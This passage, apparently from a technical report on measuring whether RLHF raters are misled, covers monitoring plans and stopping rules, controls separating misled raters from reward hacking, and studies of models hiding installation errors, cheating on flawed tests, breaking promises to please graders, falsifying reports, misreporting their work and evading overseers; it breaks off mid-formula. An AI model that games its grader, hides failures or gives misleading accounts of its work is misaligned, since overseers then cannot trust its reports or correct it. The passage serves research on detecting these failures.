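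Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead tracked the errors that ordinary judges make naturally. Every 25 training steps, they had each model answer the same 300 hidden questions in medicine or science, and compared the training judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three stronger models from different companies. They took the criteria that the training judge had started to mark as met since the last checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

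This is the share of approved items that are wrong, not a false positive rate. It would also rise if real improvement slowed while the judge kept making mistakes at the same pace, because a smaller share of the new approvals would be deserved. There is stronger evidence that quality suffered from HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

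A panel that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric omits. Even with the strong training judge, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the starting model. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate and less concise. At least one of the frozen judges should grade the outputs without the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way than a panel of frontier models to detect when improvement stops. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's own score peaked only at the end. Nobody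 has shown that the signal works outside rubric training, but a developer could use it to decide which checkpoints to send to raters.

### What a monitoring plan costs

None of these experiments had human raters judge outputs at every checkpoint, because of the cost. Suppose a developer is training a model that gets about 70% of the hidden tasks right, and wants to detect a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 40%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, that takes 356 wrong outputs per checkpoint. Only 30% of outputs are wrong, so raters have to judge about 1,190 outputs per checkpoint. Six checkpoints take about 7,100 ratings, or about 355 hours of work at three minutes each. Rating the starting model as well adds about 59 hours.

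These totals assume independent verdicts. Correlation between one rater's verdicts could nearly double the totals, as in the earlier example. Using the answer key to show raters only 356 wrong and 356 right outputs per checkpoint reduces the rating time for all six checkpoints to about 214 hours.

The timing of the ratings also affects how many are needed. If the developer waits until the run is over, raters can judge all the checkpoints in mixed sessions, but by then it is too late to stop the run. A developer who wants warnings during training must collect ratings in rounds, and the raters may change between rounds. Rating the starting model's outputs again in every round solves this problem but brings the total to about 14,200 ratings, or 712 hours.

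A less time-consuming check is to include the fixed set of wrong outputs described earlier in every round. With 50 of them per round, the raters' acceptance rate would have to shift by about 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. With 200, a shift of nine points would be detectable, but the check would take 60 hours over six rounds.

The answer key and the frozen judges cost much less than raters. A developer can run them on dozens of checkpoints and use raters only at the start of training, at the early checkpoints, and in any stretch where the training signal keeps rising after correctness has stopped improving.

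### False alarms and a stopping rule

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If raters' judgement never changes and the developer runs six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The chance is nearer 20% when all six tests compare a checkpoint with the same ratings of the starting model, because false alarms then tend to occur together. Either figure is too high for an alarm that stops an expensive training run.

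One remedy is to make each test stricter by dividing the 5% threshold by six. Each checkpoint then needs about 550 wrong outputs instead of 356, and the six need about 11,000 ratings in total. Another is to fit a straight line through the false positive rates of all seven models and test the trend once. With 356 wrong outputs per model, this has about a 94% chance of detecting a steady climb from 30% to 40%, versus 80% when comparing only the first and last models. The trend test suits a report written after training, but its result comes too late to stop a run.

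For stopping, a two-stage rule is cheaper:

1. Compare each checkpoint with the starting model, on matched questions or within levels of difficulty. Raise a flag if its false positive rate is higher by more than chance would explain 95% of the time, which is about seven points with 356 wrong outputs for each.
2. After a flag, pause training and measure both models again with new hidden tasks and new raters. If the second test also shows a significant rise, stop the run. If it doesn't, continue.
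3. Stop as well if the answer key shows that correctness has dropped significantly below its best level while the training signal has gone on rising, and the drop shows up again on new tasks.
4. After stopping, go back to the checkpoint with the highest correctness. If several are too close to separate, take the one with the lowest false positive rate.

Under this rule, the raters' verdicts have at most about a 1.5% chance of wrongly ending a run, because two rises in a row would have to occur by chance. An unnecessary pause takes 119 hours of rating. But the rule is less sensitive, because a real ten-point rise has an 80% chance of passing each stage and so a 64% chance of passing both at a given checkpoint. If the rise continues, the next checkpoint gives another chance to catch it.

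Each checkpoint should be compared with the starting model rather than the previous checkpoint. If the false positive rate rose by three points at every checkpoint, no single increase would reach the seven-point threshold, but by the third checkpoint the rate would be nine points above the starting model's.

In the invented run, checkpoint 3 is five points above the start and isn't flagged. Checkpoint 4 is 11 points above, so the developer pauses and repeats the test. If the repeat confirms the rise, checkpoint 2 is probably the best copy to keep. About 1,190 tasks are too few to distinguish its 70% correctness from checkpoint 3's 71%, and raters catch more of its errors.

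The chosen checkpoint's measured correctness will be slightly too high, because it was chosen partly for a lucky score on the hidden tasks. The developer should therefore hold back a final set of tasks that is not used in any stopping decision, and test the chosen model on it once. Otherwise the developer gradually ends up optimising for the hidden tasks too.

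## Telling misled raters from ordinary reward hacking

Suppose a developer has followed a model through training, and approval has risen from 55% to 65% while correctness has stayed at 50%. At least five explanations fit:

- The model exploits the reward model. If the approval figure came from a reward model or an AI judge, people may like the outputs no better than before.
- The model could not have answered the questions. Its input lacked the necessary information.
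- The raters lacked information and could not see the evidence that would have exposed the errors.
- All outputs became more pleasing. A friendlier tone or tidier layout made raters accept more right and wrong outputs alike.
- Wrong outputs became more convincing, and the raters' judgement got worse.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the model usually lacked the text it needed, and people also found its wrong answers more convincing. Each control below tests only some of the explanations.

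### What each control can exclude

Human raters who supplied no training data can judge outputs from before and after training. If they also approve more of the later outputs, quirks of the reward model can't be the whole explanation. If they don't, the model has learned to satisfy the reward model or the particular tastes of the original raters. But these raters may have the same blind spots as the original ones, so their approval doesn't rule out the other four explanations.

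An oracle-reward control can show that the flawed signal, rather than the training algorithm, caused the change, as Zhou's control did for an AI judge. If correctness rises in the control run, the model was also able to learn something about the task.

The control doesn't show whether the fault lies in the raters' judgements or in the reward model's imperfect predictions of them. To find out, the developer could add a third run that uses raters' judgements directly as the reward. But at three minutes each, judging one output for each of the 31,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' recipe would take 1,550 hours.

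A control that rewards only the final answer can also leave the model arguing badly, as happened with Wen and colleagues' reading control. One remedy is to give every wrong output the lowest possible score and score the right ones with the ordinary training signal, so the model is still rewarded for its arguments, but only when they support right answers.

For an information check, the developer collects exactly what the model, the reward model and the raters each received, after any shortening by the software. People without a time limit, or a strong AI model, then try to answer the questions from each version. Chandna and colleagues ran this kind of check and found that most of the shortened stories no longer contained the answer. Passing the check rules out a missing answer or missing evidence as the cause, but raters may still have been unable to find the evidence in time, since a sentence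 in a 5,000-token passage is easy to miss in three minutes.

### The same error in two styles

A trained model may make different errors from its starting version and also present them differently. Matching questions, as Wen and colleagues did, keeps the wrong answer the same but lets the argument for it change. To separate the two effects, the developer can have each model rewrite the other's outputs in its own style without changing the answer or the reasoning. Different raters then judge the two versions of each output. These invented figures show the share of wrong outputs that raters accept:

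| | Old style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| Errors from before training | 30% | 42% |
| Errors from after training | 38% | 52% |

Acceptance rises by 22 points from the top left (old errors, old style) to the bottom right (new errors, new style). The new style raises acceptance of the old errors by 12 points and of the new errors by 14, an average of 13. The new errors raise acceptance by 8 points in the old style and 10 in the new style, an average of 9. Style therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the rise.

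The test also needs right outputs, because a pleasing style may raise their acceptance just as much. Suppose the new style raises raters' acceptance of the old model's wrong outputs from 30% to 42%. If it also raises acceptance of the right outputs from 80% to 88%, d′ stays near 1.4, so raters have become more approving but no worse at telling right from wrong. If acceptance of the right outputs stays at 80%, d′ falls to about 1.0, and the new style helps mainly the wrong outputs.

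Rewriting can spoil the comparison by introducing new errors. For example, a trained model asked to rewrite an argument may add an invented statistic. Someone has to compare each rewrite with its original, and the developer should decide beforehand whether invented evidence counts as style or as an error. Detecting a ten-point rise requires 356 wrong outputs per style and as many right ones. That makes 1,424 verdicts, or about 71 hours at three minutes each.

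### More time or tools

A comparison group of raters with more time or better tools also helps to separate the explanations. Suppose ordinary raters accept 30% of wrong outputs before training and 50% after, while raters with extra help accept 20% and 22%. The raters with help still catch most of the errors, so nearly all of the rise depends on the ordinary raters' limits. If the raters with help instead go from 20% to 40%, the wrong outputs have become more convincing even to them.

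Giving raters extra help can show that they missed an error, but not why they missed it. A rater who catches an error after an hour may have missed it earlier because the writing was confident, the code was hard to follow, or three minutes was too short to read everything. The result also depends on which tools the developer supplies. The white lines in OpenAI's robot experiment worked because they supplied missing information about depth, which an extra hour with the original video might not have done.

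### Designs against explanations

In the table, "open" means that an explanation still fits whatever the result. The other entries give the result that would count against it.

| Design | Reward model exploited | Question unanswerable | Raters lacked information | All outputs more pleasing | Wrong outputs more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal against answer key | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
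| Fresh human raters | They approve more too | Open | Open | Open | They accept no more wrong outputs |
| Oracle-reward control | Open | Correctness rises | Open | Open | Open |
| Information check | Open | The model's input contains the answer | Raters had the evidence | Open | Open |
| Same errors in old and new styles | People accept the new style more | Open | Open | Right outputs gain less than wrong ones | Neither new style nor new errors gain acceptance |
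| More time or tools | Open | Open | The help changes nothing | Open | Open |

Plotting the training signal against an answer key is the cheapest design and the least informative, because no person judges the answers. It can show that the signal has stopped tracking correctness, but not that anyone was misled. Approval rates alone can't separate the last two explanations either. Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the rates more precise but doesn't rule out any explanation.

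No single design is enough to tell misled raters from ordinary reward hacking. The information check should come first, because it needs no training run and a failure would undermine the results of the later designs. The oracle-reward control then tests whether the training signal caused the change, and fresh raters who judge both styles show whether people are misled. Raters with more time are worth adding if the first three designs point to convincing errors.

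### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater who lacks information can reason correctly and still be misled. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF teaches a model when its raters see only part of what it did. In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software while the rater reads a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. If an installation fails, the log contains nothing about it, and the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

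In their notation, s is what really happened, G(s) is its true value, and o is what the rater saw. The rater's belief B(s′ | o) gives a probability to each thing that might have happened. The apparent value is the average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Standard RLHF assumes that raters saw everything, so it treats their choices as evidence about G when they are evidence about G_obs. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the apparent value (plus a constant that makes no difference). The training signal then favours the model with the highest average apparent value, J_obs, even if another model has a higher average true value, J.

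The gap between the two averages has two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which things look better than they are, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the average amount by which they look worse:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

When neither model is best on both counts, the model that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best model, so its J_obs − J is larger. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both, which is the core of their theorem. They call it deceptive inflation when a model has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the model it is compared with, and overjustification when it has a lower E⁻ but also a lower J, meaning that it sacrifices real value to make its good work visible.

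Some invented values illustrate this in the log example. A successful installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message −5, a failure with a hidden message −6, and a skipped installation 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success always appears in the log. A rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance of a skipped installation, so the rater values it at 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 0 = −1.2.

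| What the assistant does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 4.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks 1.9 points better to raters, so RLHF would teach the assistant to hide them. This raises the overestimation error from 0 to 2.4, which is deceptive inflation. The incentive disappears once raters think a blank log has more than an 83% chance of being a hidden failure, because they then value a blank log below −5 and showing the error scores higher.

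Warning raters about a known trick can therefore remove the reward for it, but suspicious raters can create another problem, called overjustification. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default. If raters assume that a missing entry means the assistant skipped the work, training favours long, detailed logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues tested both examples in tiny simulations. In the first, the learned behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted, and in the second it did so in all but four of the settings they tried.

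In the theory, if a right output is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and raters give firm verdicts, then E⁺ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and E⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. Among the hundred outputs with 55% approval, E⁺ was 0.15 and E⁻ was 0.10. Approval can rise to 65% with correctness unchanged if E⁺ grows to 0.25 or if E⁻ shrinks to zero. Either change is consistent with the theorem, so only measurement can show which one has happened.

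Missing information is therefore an alternative to the explanation that wrong outputs became convincing, but it can also be what made them convincing. The obvious remedy is to show raters more, which is easier than adjusting RLHF for what they couldn't see. Even a developer who knows exactly what raters believed can't fully make that adjustment if two outcomes look identical to them, because their choices then give only an average value for the pair. In four small tests where ordinary RLHF learned the wrong behaviour, a version that accounted for the raters' limited view found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three to luck.

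The theorem compares ideal end points, assuming unlimited ratings, perfect optimisation and a single rater whose goals never change. It doesn't predict how far a real training run would go in either direction. "Deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, since the assistant in the example would learn to hide errors even if it had no concept of a rater.

### OpenAI's test of whether a model follows its grader

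Some models may have learned the more general strategy of working out what their grader rewards and producing it. A grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model, a set of tests or an AI judge. This strategy could affect the controls above, because a model that adapts to its grader may write differently when it detects signs of an audit. The false positive rate in the audit would then understate the rate in training.

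In July 2026, OpenAI published a test for this that it had developed with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, summarise it on OpenAI's alignment blog, and their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the details. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. To measure it, they change those beliefs:

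1. An AI model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, which describe a grader that prefers one coding style and a rival authority that prefers the opposite. The rival is the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
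3. Both copies do the same coding tasks.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses a given style.

The measure, which they call the grader gap, is:

grader gap = (rate of a style when the grader wants it and the rival doesn't) − (rate when the rival wants it and the grader doesn't)

The styles are choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and a model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 points.

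Every document set needs a rival because of a problem in early trials. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law prefers a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to obey EU law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that learns only what the grader likes might use that style because it assumes users like it too. The researchers used training documents instead of a statement in the prompt because capable models often recognise one as a test.

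The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from a run that trained it for capabilities without safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but the evidence was mixed on two other sets.

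The promise task also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its work without it. The researchers taught some copies of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught others the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
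|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers got a similar pattern on a task that tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

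Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known habits. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The method identified the right authority for the first two. The version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

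The o3 evidence comes from one training run. The researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, so a gap near zero on a new model might just mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Training on 20 million tokens of invented documents might also change a model in ways unrelated to the grader, although such changes would not easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints.

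The test also doesn't measure whether anyone was misled, because its grader is automated and most of its outcomes are matters of style. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately, as the OpenAI post points out. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit without representing a grader at all, and another may think constantly about its grader and still do honest work.

The method could be adapted to human raters by teaching one copy of a model that raters look up every statistic and another that they never do. If the second copy invented more statistics, the model's misleading outputs would depend on what it expects raters to notice. If both invented the same number, the more likely cause would be a habit from training, provided that both copies believed what they were taught.

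### Claims that depart from the model's own belief

A wrong claim can be an honest mistake, or the model can hold the right information and claim something else. *Machine Bullshit* separates these with an experiment on shopping advice. A user asks an AI assistant for a product with a certain feature, and the researchers control what the assistant knows about the cheapest product. Its private information states that the product has the feature, states that it doesn't, or leaves the matter open. An AI judge then records what the assistant claimed. These are the results for Llama 3, in the version with eight billion parameters:

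| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | Claimed the feature was present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The middle row resembles the unanswerable questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment, since the assistant could only guess. But in the last row, the assistant had the right information, so missing information can't explain why its false claims rose by 56 points. A general shift toward positive claims isn't enough to explain the rise either. If we treat the claims as raters' verdicts on products with and without the feature, d′ drops from about 2.3 to 1.5, so the claims tracked the facts less well after training.

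The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about each feature and took the probability of its first answer token as its belief. After RLHF, the model's beliefs remained more accurate than its claims. They conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. Their Bullshit Index measures this as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and 1 means that they are unrelated.

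Suppose a model believes, with equal confidence, that 50 statements are probably true and 50 are probably false. If it asserts only the first 50, the index is 0. If it asserts 45 of the first group and 40 of the second, the correlation between belief and assertion is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also have an index of 0, because the formula ignores the direction of the correlation. The index therefore measures indifference to the truth, and a developer has to check the sign of the correlation to detect systematic lying.

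This helps explain how a model can gain approval without becoming more accurate, but it doesn't show how the claims affected anyone's judgement. A shopper who can't see the product's details is in the same position as the rater with the incomplete log. The belief measure is also uncertain, because a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not reflect whatever drives its sales talk.

### Probing what a model knows about its proxy

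In the log example and the shopping experiment, training favoured claims that people couldn't check. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, instead studied a flawed automatic check and asked when a model begins to understand the flaw. They trained seven open models on programming problems, rewarding them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three deliberate loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. They measured correctness with a complete set of tests that didn't affect the reward.

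The share of programs that passed the flawed tests rose to 0.86, while the share that passed the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end, nearly 65% of the programs were outright cheats, which passed the flawed tests but failed almost all of the complete ones.

At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model about a fixed set of programs to test whether it could tell that a program was wrong, expected the flawed tests to accept it, and could explain the loophole. Two AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 5. The three scores rose in that order, all before cheating became frequent. When a checkpoint had high scores but little cheating, heavy cheating followed. In one example, the model returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and at step 40 it judged this correct. At step 80 it was unsure. By step 140 it stated that the trick didn't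 solve the problem, and submitted it because the tests would accept it.

They also switched the reward to the complete tests partway through training. Visible cheating fell, but the model could still explain the loopholes, and cheating returned quickly once they restored the flawed tests. A late switch to an oracle reward can therefore hide what a model has learned, so an oracle-reward control should start from the same untrained checkpoint as the main run.

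All three loopholes are ordinary reward hacking, because a programmer who read the code would notice tricks such as an object that equals everything. Between writing honest programs and cheating, the model went through a period when more of its programs passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete tests. Those programs are more like the ones that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters, who relied on a few easy tests of their own. But no person judged any of the programs, so the study can't show whether the model would also learn what human raters miss.

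Beigi and colleagues also found directions in the model's activations that matched the three kinds of knowledge. Removing these directions reduced cheating and left most of the model's coding ability intact, which suggests that the knowledge contributes to the cheating. This is a stronger result than Wen and colleagues got from their probe for wrong programs, but the loopholes in Beigi and colleagues' study were few and easy to describe.

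### Why asking the model doesn't settle it

The simplest check is to ask the model whether it cut corners, but its answer may be unreliable. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, which it defines as pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model attempted to cheat. The models didn't reliably report this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, the five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. They often admitted what they had done, but more than half of the time they did not call it wrong. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the tests concerned cybersecurity, so the rates may differ for essays or advice.

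Asking models about hypothetical situations works no better. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked five models whether they would take shortcuts in hypothetical dilemmas, then gave them coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating. GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in the dilemmas but cheated on 86% of the impossible tasks. Across the models and levels of pressure, stated willingness and actual cheating had a rank correlation of 0.30, which could easily be due to chance in so small a sample.

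In that study, only 72 of the 264 cheating episodes (27%) ended with the model clearly telling the user that the task and its tests conflicted. If a model edits the tests so that they pass, its report that all tests pass is literally true. A rater who reads only that report has no reason to object, just as the rater in the log example sees no error message.

Written reasoning is incomplete evidence too. In Højmark and colleagues' evaluations, the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted it in 39% to 42%. These results also weaken Beigi and colleagues' measurements, which rely on the model's answers to direct questions. Beigi and colleagues used scores from the same answers to find their activation directions, so the directions aren't an independent check. Less cheating after removing the directions is better evidence, because it doesn't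 depend on the model's honesty.

Even an honest self-report could fail to reveal that a model is misleading raters. A model may invent statistics only because outputs with statistics scored higher during training. If asked, it could truthfully deny trying to mislead raters, even though they were accepting the invented figures.

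## Testing for an approaching capability threshold

A developer who can't trust a model's own account of its work has to rely on raters, and so needs to know how much longer they can judge that work reliably. This requires measuring how close the model is to the raters' capability threshold, ideally before the model reaches it.

### When approval carries no information

Raters have reached the threshold when they accept wrong outputs as often as right ones. Their approval of an output is then no evidence that the output is right. If c is correctness, then:

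share of approved outputs that are right = (c × true positive rate) / (c × true positive rate + (1 − c) × false positive rate)

The table shows a model that is right half of the time, judged by raters who always accept 80% of its right outputs.

| False positive rate | Approved outputs that are right | Rejected outputs that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 22% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 62% | 29% | 0.8 |
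| 70% | 53% | 40% | 0.3 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 47% | 67% | −0.4 |

At a false positive rate of 70%, an approved output is barely more likely to be correct than one chosen at random. Above 80%, outputs that raters reject are more likely to be correct than those they approve.

These rates also determine how strongly training favors right outputs over wrong ones. If the reward is approval, a right output earns it 80% of the time. In the first row, a wrong output earns it 30% of the time, so right outputs have a 50-point advantage. The advantage falls to ten points at a false positive rate of 70%, and to zero at the threshold.

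The share of approved outputs that are right is a poor measure of how near the threshold is, because it also depends on the model. If a model is right 90% of the time and its raters are at the threshold, 90% of approved outputs are right, and the raters look excellent. Writing the formula in terms of odds separates the two:

odds that an approved output is right = odds that any output is right × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

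The raters contribute the ratio in brackets, which is 2.7 in the first row of the table, 1.1 at a false positive rate of 70%, and 1 at the threshold.

In one set-up, Wen and colleagues' readers had already passed this point, with a d′ of about −0.4 after the model was trained. The model's correctness had stayed near 50%, so greater ability was not the cause. A test for a capability threshold therefore has to vary the model's ability separately from how long it has trained on approval.

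Measured values of d′ are never exactly zero, so a developer needs a warning line above zero. One choice is 0.5, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 63% when the true positive rate is 80%. With 356 right and 356 wrong outputs, the 95% range around d′ is about ±0.2, so a measured value below 0.7 should trigger a warning.

### Why one comparison can't locate it

Suppose d′ was 1.4 before training and 0.8 after it. The developer knows that raters got worse, but not how much more the model can be trained before they fail. A straight line through the two points predicts failure after about one and a third more training runs of the same size. Even if the decline is linear, sampling error in the two measurements allows anything from about 0.7 to three runs.

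A line drawn through two points may also be wrong, because raters' judgement could decline slowly and then collapse, or fall early and level off. Training on approval may make the model both more able and more persuasive, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. It also covers only one group of raters, so the developer can't tell whether better raters would still have judged well.

### Several models against several grades of rater

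A design that can locate the threshold tests several models of rising ability with several grades of rater:

1. Choose at least four models, and rank them by their scores on separate tasks that have an answer key.
2. Use the same training recipe for all of them, so that the main difference is ability.
3. Have each model answer the same hidden tasks.
4. Have novices, trained raters, untimed experts and experts with AI help judge the outputs.
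5. Calculate d′ for every pairing of a model with a grade of rater.

These invented values of d′ show how to read the results:

| | Novices | Trained raters | Untimed experts | Experts with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Model 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Model 4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Novices reach their threshold at model 4. Trained raters score the same on each model as novices did on the previous one, so they will probably fail at model 5. Untimed experts judging model 4 do as well as trained raters judging model 1. If the pattern holds, the experts will score 1.4 on model 5 and 0.9 on model 6, and fail at model 8. A forecast four models ahead is unreliable, but the developer can check it at model 5 and revise it.

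On tasks with an answer key, the key determines which outputs are right. On other tasks, stronger judges check the verdicts of weaker ones. Untimed experts check novices and trained raters, and AI-assisted experts check untimed experts. No stronger group can check the AI-assisted experts, so the developer can measure their errors only on tasks with a key.

The order of the grades also needs checking. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Experts with AI help may therefore be weaker judges than experts without it. That help may also be worst where experts need it most. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that an AI judge was 15.5 points less accurate on questions where the model couldn't improve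 a flawed answer without a user's feedback.

Experts would account for most of the rating hours. With 356 right and 356 wrong outputs per model, novices and trained raters would together need about 285 hours at three minutes per output. If experts spent an hour on each output, the two expert groups would need 1,600 hours for just 100 right and 100 wrong outputs per model, and the smaller sample would widen the range around d′ to about ±0.4. Without an answer key, one group of experts would also have to judge everything the raters saw, adding about 2,850 hours.

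A grid of this kind can also show whether hiring better raters would solve the problem or only postpone it. On one account, a model learns to exploit its judge when the judge is weak compared with the model. On another, the judge's own quality matters, however able the model is. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) points out that telling these apart requires pairings with a similar gap but different judges. It measures the gap as:

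gap = logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy)

The gap is logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, accuracy is the model's share of right answers, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). The gap is about 2.2 both for a judge with an AUC of 0.90 and a model that is 50% accurate, and for a judge with an AUC of 0.98 and a model that is 85% accurate. If the model with the weaker judge starts cheating sooner, the gap can't be the whole explanation. The study covered small models trained with AI judges, most of them larger than the models. The one smaller judge was about as good at the task as the model it judged, so the study can't settle what happens when a model is well ahead of its judge.

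### Sandwiching

The idea of using stronger judges to check weaker ones comes from Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Cotra wanted a way to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Some models could already outdo some people at some tasks, while experts could still outdo the models. Cotra proposed "sandwiching" a model between these two groups and helping the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgement. For example, expert programmers would train a model to write short functions, and then people who can't code would try to train one to the same standard. The non-coders might use AI explanations, split the problem into pieces, or get better instructions.

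In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, Cotra stressed that experts in this arrangement must have no part in the weaker group's training. Another commenter suggested that an easy way to create a weaker group is to take people who can do the task and give them too little time or withhold some of the facts.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first version at Anthropic, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam and from QuALITY, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. They had five minutes for QuALITY, which was not enough time to read the story. They answered some questions alone and others while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes.

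| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model or people alone, but worse than the experts. They also became overconfident. When their combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

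The experiment had only five participants per task, and the researchers removed one from each task for scoring too high without the model's help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). They say this was necessary to keep the participants weaker than the model, but the removals also made it harder to detect cases where the model's help is useless. A threshold test should classify raters by their measured scores, since a recruit who looks like a novice may perform like an expert. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real raters don't.

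Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) measures how close non-experts can get to expert supervision when they direct a model whose work they can't check. But sandwiching studies usually test a way of helping the weaker group on one model at a time, while finding a threshold requires repeating the test on a series of models and watching the weaker group's judgement decline. Sandwiching may also have had little influence on everyday practice so far, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using scalable-oversight methods in production.

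### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many AI models against one another in four games. In each, one model acts as an overseer and another tries to get past it. Every model gets a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, then:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

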